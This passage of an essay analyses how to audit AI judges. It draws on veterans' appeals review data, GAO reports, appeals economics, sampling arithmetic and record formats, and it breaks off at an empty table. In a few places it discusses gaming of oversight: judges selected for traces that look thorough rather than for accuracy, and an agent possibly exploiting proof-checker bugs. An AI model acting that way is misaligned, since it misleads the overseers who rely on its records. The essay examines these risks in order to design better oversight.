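The drafts the team read were chosen at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other respect. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used this random selection to measure the effect of review across nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. One of them, David Ames, had run the Board's review office. They found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands, and their estimates were precise, so a shortage of data does not explain the result. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans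 suffer*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), two of the researchers add that decisions the team had passed as error-free were about as likely to be appealed as decisions nobody had reviewed.

If judges learned from the memos, or took more care because the team might pick any draft, their unreviewed decisions would have improved too, and the comparison would not show that benefit. The study is strong evidence that reviewing a draft did not make that draft more likely to be upheld in court, but weaker evidence about the program's effect on the Board as a whole.

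### A 94% accuracy rate and an 80% remand rate

The Board reported an accuracy rate of 94% for 2018, and its reported rate had stayed between 91% and 95% for over a decade. Yet the court sent back most of the decisions that veterans appealed.

These figures differ partly because the accuracy rate covers a random sample of all drafts, while the remand rate covers only appeals. At a 2023 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024), the Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, testified that over 92% of its decisions go unappealed. So of every 100 decisions, at most 8 go to court. If the court sends back 80% of those, about 6 return to the Board, which would fit an accuracy rate of 94% if all the other decisions were correct. But a veteran may leave a wrong decision unappealed for lack of money or patience, and one who received too much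 has no reason to appeal.

The drafts that the team had passed are a better test of whether the attorneys were finding the errors that mattered to the court. When veterans appealed those decisions, the court still sent back about three-quarters of them. It should have sent back far fewer if the attorneys had been finding those errors. On the same decisions, the attorneys identified defective explanations at only one-sixth of the court's rate.

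Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the program's failure was "likely by design". Each error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate, so the Board could not both look accurate and find many errors to correct. In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues write that the Board used the program to "mollify external oversight bodies", above all Congress. Ames told Stanford News, in *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), that some of the Board's most talented attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors. The attorneys' lenient counting also limited what the program could achieve, because attorneys who object to about 6% of drafts can change at most about 6% of the decisions they review.

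The Board denies that remands are a fair measure of its mistakes. Arnold testified that 78% of appeals come back under agreements between the two sides' lawyers, without a court judge seeing them, and that few of these veterans end up with more money. When the court's judges rule on the merits, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse only one or two dozen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that such agreements generally acknowledge an error by the department or a need for more information. But about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand were inadequate explanations. The experiment therefore shows that review did not produce explanations the court would accept, but it is weaker evidence of whether veterans received the right benefits.

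### What the GAO found

By the time GAO investigated, the Board's reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and a majority of the review attorneys and their chief had to agree before they could send a judge feedback. The errors they recorded most often differed from the court's main complaint. Under the newer of the Board's two appeals systems, 31% of recorded errors were cases sent back to the benefits office without good grounds, the most common error.

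In fiscal year 2022, the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under that system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. From this, GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions contained an error of the kinds that the Board counts. The range accounts for chance in which drafts the Board sampled but not for errors that the reviewers missed, and a larger sample would have reduced only the first source of uncertainty.

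The Board could not fully support its own figures either. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined. It supplied two versions of other data and could not explain the differences. Judges were free to ignore the memos, and the Board did not track whether they corrected the errors. GAO had already criticized the Board's sampling and accuracy calculations in 2002, according to its *VA Disability Benefits* (2005).

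GAO reports that in December 2024 the Board adopted a written procedure under which a second official checks the calculation and judges have 10 days to respond to each memo. The Board also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate". As of March 2025, it had not finished a plan for studying the causes of errors and remands, and it still disagreed with GAO's recommendation to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. *H.R. 6698*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, would require the Board to report what contributes to remands.

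Judges now seem to accept nearly all the feedback. An earlier update, GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*, gives a rejection rate of 0.35% between October 2023 and April 2024. But CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, which includes figures for 2025, reports that the court still returns about 80% of the Board decisions it reviews. Accepting feedback does not correct errors that the reviewers miss.

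The Board objected to a consistency study because its judges must be independent, but that concern doesn't apply to a company comparing an AI judge's verdicts on similar cases. The Social Security Administration has used "heat maps" of its judges' decisions to see whether an error is widespread or comes from one judge. A similar map for an AI judge could show whether its errors cluster around one requirement, such as the one about data loss.

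### Complaints as a way to choose cases

Courts mostly let the losing party decide which cases they review. Shavell (1995) argued that this makes use of what litigants know about mistakes and keeps costs low, because the higher court has to look at only some of the cases. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the central condition. Let $R_e$ be what a losing party can expect to gain from an appeal if the decision was wrong, $R_n$ the expected gain if it was right, and $A$ the cost of appealing. Only the victims of errors appeal if

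$$R_e > A > R_n$$

Suppose that $10,000 is at stake, and that an appeal succeeds 60% of the time against a wrong decision but 10% of the time against a right one. The expected gains from appealing are then $6,000 and $1,000. If an appeal costs $500, everyone who loses has a reason to appeal. A $1,000 fee raises the cost to $1,500, so appealing is still worthwhile against a wrong decision but not against a right one. If appeals cost too much even for people who were wrongly decided against, a subsidy can make appealing worthwhile for them.

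This works only if the reviewer judges each complaint on its merits. Edward Schwartz criticized Shavell for assuming that appeals judges draw no conclusions from the fact that someone appealed. But if judges reversed decisions just because someone appealed, everyone who lost would have reason to appeal, and an appeal would no longer be a sign of error.

Losing parties also differ in their ability to complain. In *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, Hübert (2019) uses a mathematical model to show that when trial judges strongly dislike being overruled, appeals can lead even an unbiased judge to favor the party with more resources. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that courts where many people have no lawyer cannot rely on procedures that only capable litigants can use, and must manage their own accuracy.

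Appeals are least effective as a check on decisions when only one party can appeal. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, models a decision-maker who would like to depart from the correct decision but can predict who will appeal. If the correct award is $10,000 and an appeal costs each side $1,000, the threat of appeal from both sides keeps the award between $9,000 and $11,000. If only the claimant can appeal, an award below $9,000 will still be appealed, but there is no limit on how high the award can go. Shavell's examples include Social Security benefits, and veterans' benefits work in much the same way.

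Many AI verdicts, like a mistaken pass in the bug-fix case, have no party who would complain. When a judge gives a bad answer a high score during training, no particular person loses anything at that moment. When an AI monitor clears a harmful command, the people the command may harm do not know there was a verdict.

Developers have a reason to object to a mistaken fail, so a company that relied on complaints would hear mostly about verdicts that were too strict. If it adjusted the AI judge after each justified complaint, it could make the judge more and more lenient without seeing the mistaken passes this caused.

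### Choosing what to audit

Without useful complaints, the company has to choose cases itself. In *Judicial Auditing*, Spitzer and Talley (2000) model a higher court that chooses which decisions to review because the lower court may be imprecise or biased. A higher court worried about imprecision tends to review decisions for both sides evenly, while one worried about bias chooses cases according to what the lower court decided. In *A Model of Hierarchical Judicial Auditing*, Talley studies how the outcome depends on the cost of review, how far apart the two courts' views are, and how large the lower court's errors are.

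If an AI judge makes scattered mistakes, a reviewer should check its passes and fails alike. If it is known to be lenient, the reviewer should focus on its passes, because a fix that a lenient judge fails is probably bad. Spitzer and Talley also suggest that having initial decision-makers with different politics can reduce the need for review. By analogy, a company could use one strict AI judge and one lenient one. A pass from the strict judge or a fail from the lenient one would need less checking than a case where they disagree.

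Software can pick out suspicious verdicts using signs, or flags, such as this kind of disagreement or a missing test. The three ways of choosing cases have different strengths.

| Method | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Represents all verdicts, so it can be used to estimate the error rate | Most individual errors, because they are outside the sample |
| Flags | Find more errors for the same amount of work | Errors that leave no sign the software looks for |
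| Complaints | Use the knowledge of the people affected | Errors that nobody notices or that help the only person who could object |

Flagged verdicts and complaints do not all need the same treatment. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) argues that the best arrangement depends on how likely an appeal is to succeed. Appeals below a certain likelihood should not be allowed. For those in a middle range, the court should first decide whether to hear the case, and above that range it should hear the case directly. A company could likewise give moderately suspicious verdicts a quick look and save the full review for those that are probably wrong.

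### What a sample of 300 verdicts can reveal

Suppose that an AI judge has given 10,000 verdicts and that 2% of them are wrong. A random sample of 300 contains about six wrong verdicts and 294 correct ones. Suppose also that the reviewer performs like the teaching experts who checked an AI judge's scores, with a catch rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10%:

$$6 \times 0.44 \approx 2.6 \qquad\qquad 294 \times 0.10 \approx 29$$

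The reviewer rejects about 32 verdicts, but fewer than three of those verdicts are wrong. A company that counted every rejection as an error would conclude that the judge is wrong almost 11% of the time, more than five times the true rate.

If the company knows the reviewer's catch rate $c$ and false alarm rate $f$, it can correct for them. Where $r$ is the share of verdicts that the reviewer rejects, the estimated error rate is

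$$\hat{w} = \frac{r - f}{c - f}$$

With 32 rejections, the formula gives an error rate of about 2%, which is correct. But a perfect judge would have drawn about 30 rejections, and the number can easily vary by ten in either direction through luck, so the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 12%. The result is also very sensitive to $f$. If the reviewer's real false alarm rate is 9% and the company believes it is 10%, the same judge draws about 29 rejections, and the formula gives an impossible error rate of −0.9%.

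The company can avoid much of this trouble by checking every rejection with a more reliable method, such as running the test that the judge skipped. These 32 follow-up checks would confirm the two or three real errors and clear the rest. The company can then estimate how many errors the sample contained by dividing the number confirmed by the catch rate.

What if the follow-up checks confirm no errors at all? The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the error rate $w$ at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

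$$(1 - cw)^{300} = 0.05$$

The limit is about 1% for a perfect reviewer ($c = 1$), about 2.3% for one who catches 44% of errors, and about 6% for one who catches only one in six, which is the rate at which the Board's attorneys found defective explanations relative to the court. If a judge is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer who catches 44% of errors would find none about 7% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a perfect reviewer.

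Reviewers can catch more errors with the same effort if software flags suspect verdicts for them. Suppose that the software flags half of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the correct ones, which is 100 wrong and 490 correct verdicts out of the 10,000. A reviewer who reads 300 of the flagged verdicts will see about 51 wrong ones and catch 22 of them, more than eight times as many as in the random sample, with 25 false alarms. But the other 100 wrong verdicts are among the 9,410 that the software did not flag, and the company would not know about them unless it also sampled from that group.

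### Finding out whether the audit works

Correcting the errors in a sample hardly changes the total number of errors. In the example, the random audit finds 2.6 of 200 wrong verdicts and leaves about 197. An audit can reduce errors substantially only if the company uses the findings to change how the judge handles other cases. If a quarter of the errors came from skipped tests, making the software withhold a verdict until every test had run could prevent about 50 errors in the next 10,000 verdicts.

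To know how many errors it is missing, the company has to measure the reviewers' catch rate. It can plant wrong verdicts among the real ones, without telling the reviewers which they are, and remove the planted ones before anyone acts on them. About 95 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate near 44% to within 10 percentage points. With only 20, the margin is about 22 points. The planted errors should be as subtle as the judge's real ones, since reviewers catch blatant mistakes more easily. The company should also include verdicts it knows to be correct, to measure false alarms.

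Planted errors test only the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. So a person outside the audit team should recheck some of the verdicts the reviewers approved, using stronger evidence than the trace. At the Board, the court did this without being asked, and its rulings showed how many faulty decisions the attorneys had approved. The people running the audit should not be rewarded for a low error count, because they can lower it by looking less carefully.

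The company must also record what happened to each confirmed error and whether the resulting changes helped. It could randomly assign new cases to the old or changed version of the judge, then use decisive tests on both groups to compare how many wrong verdicts each version gives. This would avoid the weakness in the Board experiment, where anything the judges learned from the memos could improve their decisions in both groups. Two random samples of 300 would usually be too small to detect a drop in the error rate from 2% to 1.5%, so the company should also run both versions on a larger set of cases with known answers, including many of the kind the change was meant to fix.

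## What reviewable records cost and how they change the judge

A company that wants people to review its AI judge has to pay for the records as well as the reviewers. A fuller trace takes more computation, can expose private material, takes longer to read and may lead reviewers to reject more good verdicts. If the company favors judges whose traces look thorough, it may also get judges that are better at looking thorough than at finding errors.

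### Producing, storing and reading a trace

Computation is usually the smallest expense in producing reviewable records. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on astrophysics papers with planted errors, for $0.34 to $2.41 per paper. With the same model and tools, replacing a bare prompt with structured instructions multiplied the cost by about five and the time by about six. In the small training run described earlier, a fivefold increase would raise the total cost of judging from $12 to $60. The delay could matter more, because the training program has to wait for the verdicts.

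Disk space is cheap, but storing a trace can raise privacy problems because it contains whatever the judge read. For a draft arbitration award, that includes the parties' contracts and letters, and for a bug fix it may include customers' files. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. Sixteen percent said their organization had to record information it would prefer not to, and ten respondents named privacy and consent rules as an obstacle to automatic recording. Only 18% worried that someone might reuse the records for another purpose.

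Reading takes the most time. In Los Angeles, court attorneys check requests for default judgments, which a court can grant when the person being sued does not respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attorneys spend four minutes on each debt case, although the files average 55 pages and the attorneys have to verify more than a dozen requirements. Research assistants who followed written guidelines took 14 minutes per case and found that 4% of 188 judgments the court had granted should have been refused outright.

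A reviewer's reading time also depends on the kind of error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-written legal documents, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A reviewer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in the document points to a precedent that the AI missed, so finding it means redoing the research. The missing test in the bug-fix case is easy to notice only because the rubric lists five requirements. If the fix had a danger that the rubric didn't list, the trace would have no visible gap.

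A record that points to a specific problem can save reviewers a lot of time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates the review of applications for food benefits. It assumes that a reviewer needs 10 minutes to search one part of a file, such as income, but only 5 to check a discrepancy that an AI system has flagged. If 80% of flags are real and reviewers correct 80% of those, each correction takes about 8 minutes. In the simulation, choosing files by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with flags. Nobody has yet measured these rates in a working system, and the flags would not reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned.

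### The cost of correcting one wrong verdict

False alarms take extra time, because someone has to follow up each rejection or lose good work. The Los Angeles study has enough data for a rough estimate. Worledge and colleagues had law students review debt cases, some with an AI assistant that made a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster, and their accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher.

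Suppose that an AI judge has approved 100 such cases, four of them wrongly, and that reviewers like these students recheck them all. As before, $w$ is the share of verdicts that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. If reading a case takes $t_r$ minutes and following up a rejection takes $t_f$, the time spent per wrong verdict corrected is

$$\frac{t_r + [wc + (1-w)f]\,t_f}{wc}$$

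The table uses the students' results for defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. It assumes that a follow-up always gives the right answer and takes 14 minutes, the time the research assistants took to review a case.

| Per 100 approved cases | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 577 minutes | 427 minutes |
| Wrong approvals caught (of 4) | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Correct approvals rejected (of 96) | 17.3 | 8.6 |
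| Follow-up time | 285 minutes | 168 minutes |
| Time per wrong approval corrected | 295 minutes | 181 minutes |

With the assistant, each correction takes about three hours of a reviewer's time, or $181 at $1 a minute. If the judge were wrong in only 1% of cases, each correction would take more than 11 hours. A mistaken debt judgment can lead to deductions from someone's wages, so three hours of review may well be worth the money there, but spending that long to correct one of the thousands of scores in a training run would make no sense.

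Each group's catch rate comes from only 11 reviews of seriously defective cases, and the groups differed by one catch. The evidence for the drop in false alarms is stronger. The assistant also gave the students a second AI opinion, so the table does not show how often people catch an AI judge's errors from that judge's trace alone.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a general rule for when checking stops being worthwhile. Suppose that finding an error takes $m$ minutes on average if there is one, that repairing it takes $R$ minutes, and that a missed error costs $D$ minutes of later work. Checking pays only if the error rate is above

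$$q^* = \frac{m}{D-R}$$

The threshold is about 0.85% when $m = 5$, $R = 10$ and $D = 600$. The model assumes that the checker knows the error rate and that an undiscovered error is equally likely to turn up in any minute of searching.

Above the threshold, a more accurate judge saves checking time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through. A sensible checker stops when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute of checking, and that stopping point is the same whatever the initial risk. Faster checking lowers the level of risk at which the checker stops. A company that wants fewer missed errors should therefore prioritize records that make each check quicker, such as exact quotations, over longer records.

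### Effort that the overseer can and cannot see

Records can also change how the decision-maker works. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, modeled an agency that writes a regulation and a court that can approve or block it but not rewrite it. Both prefer a better regulation, but only the agency bears the cost of the effort. The model works like this:

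1. The agency decides whether to propose a regulation. If it does, it chooses an amount of visible effort, $v$, such as compiling a detailed record, and an amount of hidden effort, $h$, such as careful scientific analysis that the court can't assess.
2. The quality of the regulation, $Q(v,h)$, rises with both kinds of effort, but each extra unit adds less. The cost, $K(v+h)$, climbs more steeply as total effort grows.
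3. The court sees $v$ but not $h$ or $Q$. It works out how much hidden effort the agency would choose at that level of $v$, and approves the regulation if the expected quality is at least as good, in the court's view, as having no new regulation.
4. The agency anticipates this. If its preferred level of visible effort would not win approval, it does the minimum that will, or drops the proposal if that costs too much.

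For any level of visible effort, the agency adds hidden effort until one more unit costs as much as it is worth:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial h} = K'(v+h)$$

More visible effort makes every further unit of effort more expensive, so the agency cuts back on hidden effort.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Let quality be $8(\sqrt{v}+\sqrt{h})$ and cost be $(v+h)^2$, and suppose the court rejects anything with expected quality below 19.5.

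| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Cost | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No court | 1 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| With the court | 3.75 | 0.25 | 19.5 | 16 | 3.5 |
| Same total effort, split evenly | 2 | 2 | 22.6 | 16 | 6.6 |
| Same quality, split evenly | 1.48 | 1.48 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 10.7 |

The court raises quality from 16 to 19.5, but the agency now puts in 15 times as much visible effort as hidden effort. An even split of the same total would produce a quality of 22.6. The court wouldn't approve an even split, because if it saw only 2 units of visible effort, it would expect about 0.6 units of hidden effort and a quality of 17.5.

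Oversight can also stop a regulation that both sides would have welcomed. If having no new regulation is worth 5 to the agency, it will not issue one that leaves it with 3.5 under the court's demands. The same regulation would give the agency 10.7 under an even split.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson prove that the agency would never be worse off, and would sometimes be better off, if the court could see its hidden effort, because the agency could then win approval with the less burdensome mix of effort. They therefore recommend making overseers more expert and making it easier for agencies to show their work. Forcing agencies to disclose more would help less, since they already have a reason to disclose whatever they can show easily. In *Working smart and hard?* (2017), Turner uses a related model and finds that court review can strengthen or weaken an agency's incentive to make an effort.

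### An AI judge chosen for its traces

Suppose a company has several versions of an AI judge, all with the same computing budget. It shows their traces to reviewers and keeps the version they approve of most often. On the bug fix, one version runs thirty quick tests and describes each one neatly. Another spends most of its budget working out exactly when an interruption could destroy a half-saved file, then runs one test at that moment. Reviewers who can't follow the code will probably prefer the thirty tests.

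If a company trains or selects a language model on reviewers' approval, that approval can shape the model's behavior much as the need for the court's approval shapes the agency's, even though the model has no career or free time to protect. A limited computing budget creates a similar tradeoff, since computing the judge uses for one kind of work is not available for the other. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can also make that reasoning less informative.

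The result could be worse with an AI judge than in the model. The model's agency makes some hidden effort because it cares about the regulation's quality, but a judge selected only for approval has no such reason. The model also assumes that the court estimates hidden effort correctly, which people reviewing AI work often fail to do, as Grunde-McLaughlin's study suggests. If reviewers overestimate hidden effort, oversight may not raise quality at all.

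But a company has options that the court in the model lacks. Its software can log much of the judge's work at almost no cost, making hidden effort visible. The company can also test whether verdicts were right and choose among versions of the judge by their confirmed errors instead of reviewers' impressions. If approval of the traces never influences training or selection, this distortion largely disappears.

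The company can also choose which visible effort to require. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's results can fail if visible and hidden effort strongly reinforce each other, because more visible effort may then lead to more hidden effort. Requiring a recorded interruption test might have this effect, since the test is far more useful if the judge has worked out when to interrupt the save. Requiring a paragraph about data loss probably wouldn't increase hidden effort.

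### Did demanding review slow American agencies?

Many legal scholars believe that strict court review has made American rulemaking slow and expensive, a claim they call the ossification thesis. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Shapiro and Murphy argue that court review gives companies a reason to submit excessive comments on rules they oppose, and that important rules often take many years.

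Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examined 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. The department's yearly output rose by more than 50% after the mid-1970s, when scholars said ossification had set in, although the thesis predicted a fall. The department also issued most rules within a year of proposing them. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification was mixed and fairly weak.

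The number of rules an agency issues also depends on how much work Congress gives it. The Fish and Wildlife Service issued far more rules after the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it the job of deciding which species to protect. The department might have issued even more without strict review, so the increase does not show that review had no effect on output.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study began measuring too late in the process. Agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal, because courts reject final rules that the proposal did not foreshadow. A study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules found that they took an average of 4 years before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. Pierce also limited the thesis to the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes, and argued that courts had become demanding well before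 1976. He conceded that nobody had systematically studied a large number of those major rules.

Other research has not settled the dispute. Yackee and Yackee's earlier *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, although this effect could fade or reverse for older proposals. Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* suggested that courts caused less delay than critics claimed but might discourage agencies from attempting complex rules. In 2025, Yackee and Yackee's *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* reported that researchers had still rarely tested the ossification thesis.

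The evidence counts against a general slowdown but provides little information about the hardest rules. A count of proposed rules also leaves out the ones an agency never attempted, which are the loss that Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model predicts. In Stiglitz's procurement study, agencies similarly awarded fewer large contracts after they had to justify them. A company that demands a documented test for every requirement should therefore watch whether people stop writing requirements that are hard to test, even if average review times look fine.

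### What people do when they must keep records

Record-keeping seems to improve behavior in some workplaces and encourage evasion in others. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 58 of the 100 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organization, and 50 of them called the changes positive. Twenty-two percent said employees had changed their behavior, for example by taking more care over customers' details. But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade the system. One described people who altered large amounts of information to meet performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

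The survey collected opinions from people recruited online, most of whom had five years' experience or less. It did not measure whether decisions improved, and some respondents may have been unaware of evasion or unwilling to report it. The responses show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

Chappidi and colleagues also describe a simple case of visible effort replacing actual effort. Some employers used badge records to check that staff came to the office, so some employees tapped their badges and left. Amazon then required visits of at least two hours, which made the record a better measure of attendance, but it still didn't measure work.

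Formal requirements to give reasons can produce equally thin results. Online platforms in the European Union must submit a statement of reasons to a public database when they restrict content. Brandes found that 18 of 25 such statements contained no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. The sample is small, and users may have received fuller explanations. Brandes also tested automatic checks of decision records and found that a false record could pass all of them. A company that rewards its AI judge for complete forms may get forms that explain little.

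### When a cheaper check is better value

A second AI verdict costs far less than a person's time. Suppose it costs $1 and disagrees with 5% of the first judge's correct verdicts, and a person settles each disagreement in 14 minutes. If the first judge's error rate is 4%, reviewers cost $1 a minute, and the second judge catches half of the first one's errors, the earlier formula gives about $98 per correction. Having people read every case with the assistant costs $181 per correction, but it corrects 3.3 of the four wrong approvals instead of two. The second verdict remains cheaper per correction as long as it catches more than about a quarter of the errors.

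Whether a second judge helps depends on how independent the two judges are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the two most similar systems' detections of planted errors had a correlation of 0.54. If two judges each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. With a correlation of 0.54, they catch only 71%. A company should therefore measure how often a second judge catches the errors the first is known to miss, instead of assuming a different model will make different mistakes.

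The second judge should not receive reassurances about the first. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short business briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer caught every wrong figure. When they gave a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs.

A spot check of outcomes is the better choice when a decisive test exists, and it can find errors that leave no sign in any trace. For food benefits, auditors in American states already re-interview a random sample of households and collect new information, so they can discover a job that the applicant left out. This is too slow to do for every application, but it shows the state which errors its ordinary reviews miss. When software can run the decisive test in seconds, as it probably can for the bug fix,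 the company may as well run it on every case.

A fuller trace is worth the extra effort when no such test exists, or when the outcome will appear only after the harm is done. No test can show whether an arbitration award is right, and a second model may misread a contract the same way the first did. The arbitrator needs to know which page supports each finding. Page references and exact quotations would be worth including, but another ten pages of the system's reasoning would mostly take up the arbitrator's time.

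## Record formats that would make audits effective

An AI judge's record is more useful the less a reviewer has to trust the judge. Reviewers need almost no trust in the judge if the record is a test that anyone can rerun, but they need a great deal if it is a paragraph of reasons. Most other formats fall between the two.

### Evidence that a reviewer can check again

To make a test rerunnable, the record must specify the exact command, the code version, and the version of every program the test relies on, because an update to one of those programs can change the result. Zhao and colleagues fixed the program versions for a benchmark of tools that check AI agents, and their script reproduced the original output byte for byte. Brandes supplies a single command that recalculates every number in the evaluation and stops with an error if any differs. The command can't repeat the collection of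 data from a website, so the files include a copy of what the site returned. An AI judge's record should likewise include a copy of anything the judge looked up online.

A rerun confirms the result, but a weak test can pass every time and still miss the fault. Suppose that the bug fix loses data only if the interruption falls within a particular 1% of the time that saving takes. A test that interrupts once at a random moment will miss the fault 99% of the time. The number of random interruptions $n$ needed for a 95% chance of finding it follows from

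$$1 - 0.99^n \geq 0.95$$

which gives 299. It would be better to stop the program after each step of the saving process, so that every stage gets a run. The record should state when the test interrupted the save, so that a reviewer can judge the test as well as its result.

For documents, the closest equivalent is an exact quotation. Software can confirm that the words appear on the cited page, so a person only has to decide whether they support the finding. But a quotation can't show what was left out, such as a later amendment that changed a quoted payment deadline. The judge could record which documents it searched and for what terms, so that the arbitrator can repeat or widen the search.

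### A proof too long to read

A machine-checked proof requires the least trust of all. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that software can check step by step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, so a person who read one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after confirming four things:

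1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The files compile without errors. Dozens of people compiled them and got the same exported proof.
3. The theorem in the files is exactly that formal statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

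Software did most of the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the full proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because a proof with a hidden extra assumption could prove anything.

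Both mathematicians used Claude Code to run their checks, even though Claude had helped to find the proof. The checking programs accepted the proof, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can rerun them. The arrangement would be poor if the result depended on Claude's opinion instead.

The checkers can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had seen no agent try this unless asked. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one that is itself formally verified. A reviewer still has to trust some software, but several small programs by different people are easier to trust than one large model.

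Software could not establish that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean, so people had to read it. They had plenty of time, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before the proof appeared. Loeffler and Stoll therefore could not have tailored the statement to the proof.

The same problem would arise if a company wanted a formal proof that the bug fix protects users' data. A developer might prove that the program can always open the file after an interruption, but an empty file would satisfy that statement. The company wants the file to contain either the complete old version or the complete new one. A reviewer could notice the difference by reading one line of the specification, but not by checking the proof.

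A reviewer who only needs to know whether a verdict is right can sometimes do without a rationale. People knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could follow the proof. Rubinstein's guide to the proof had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen numbered hypotheses it did not prove. But few AI verdicts can be confirmed without a rationale, because nobody can write a formal definition of a helpful answer or a fair award.

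### Running the judge again

Rerunning an AI judge provides much weaker evidence than rerunning a test. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from several likely continuations, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same case. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, to zero makes the output more repeatable, but small differences in how the hardware does the calculations can still change it. A company may also lose access to the model version that gave the original verdict.

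A verdict can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. If the judge makes a mistake about how the program saves files, it will probably make the same mistake on a second run, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. Disagreement is more useful, because it shows that the verdict depended partly on chance and deserves a closer look. The record should therefore include the model version, its instructions and settings, and the result of every run.

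### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

When nobody can redo the check, the AI judge can at least record its evidence before it gives a verdict. The Chenery rule excludes reasons that an agency invents after its decision, but recording evidence first also aims to keep the verdict from influencing which evidence the AI judge chooses.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested it in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five small open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of summaries, choosing one summary or declaring a tie. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so they differed little in quality. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

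The researchers labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program that extracts sentences. They sometimes swapped these labels, replaced them with meaningless badges or left them out. The judges worked under three protocols:

- **Direct verdict:** the judge chose a summary and explained the choice in two to four sentences.
- **Rubric:** the judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing.
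- **Evidence first:** the judge wrote notes on the same four qualities, with a quotation or reference to support each note, but gave no verdict. It then scored the summaries using only these notes, which it could no longer change, and the scores determined the verdict.

In the main test, the judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then learned the true labels. The summaries were the same, so the verdicts should not have changed. The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, to see whether style affected the verdict. The table gives the range across the five judges.

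| | Direct verdict | Rubric | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
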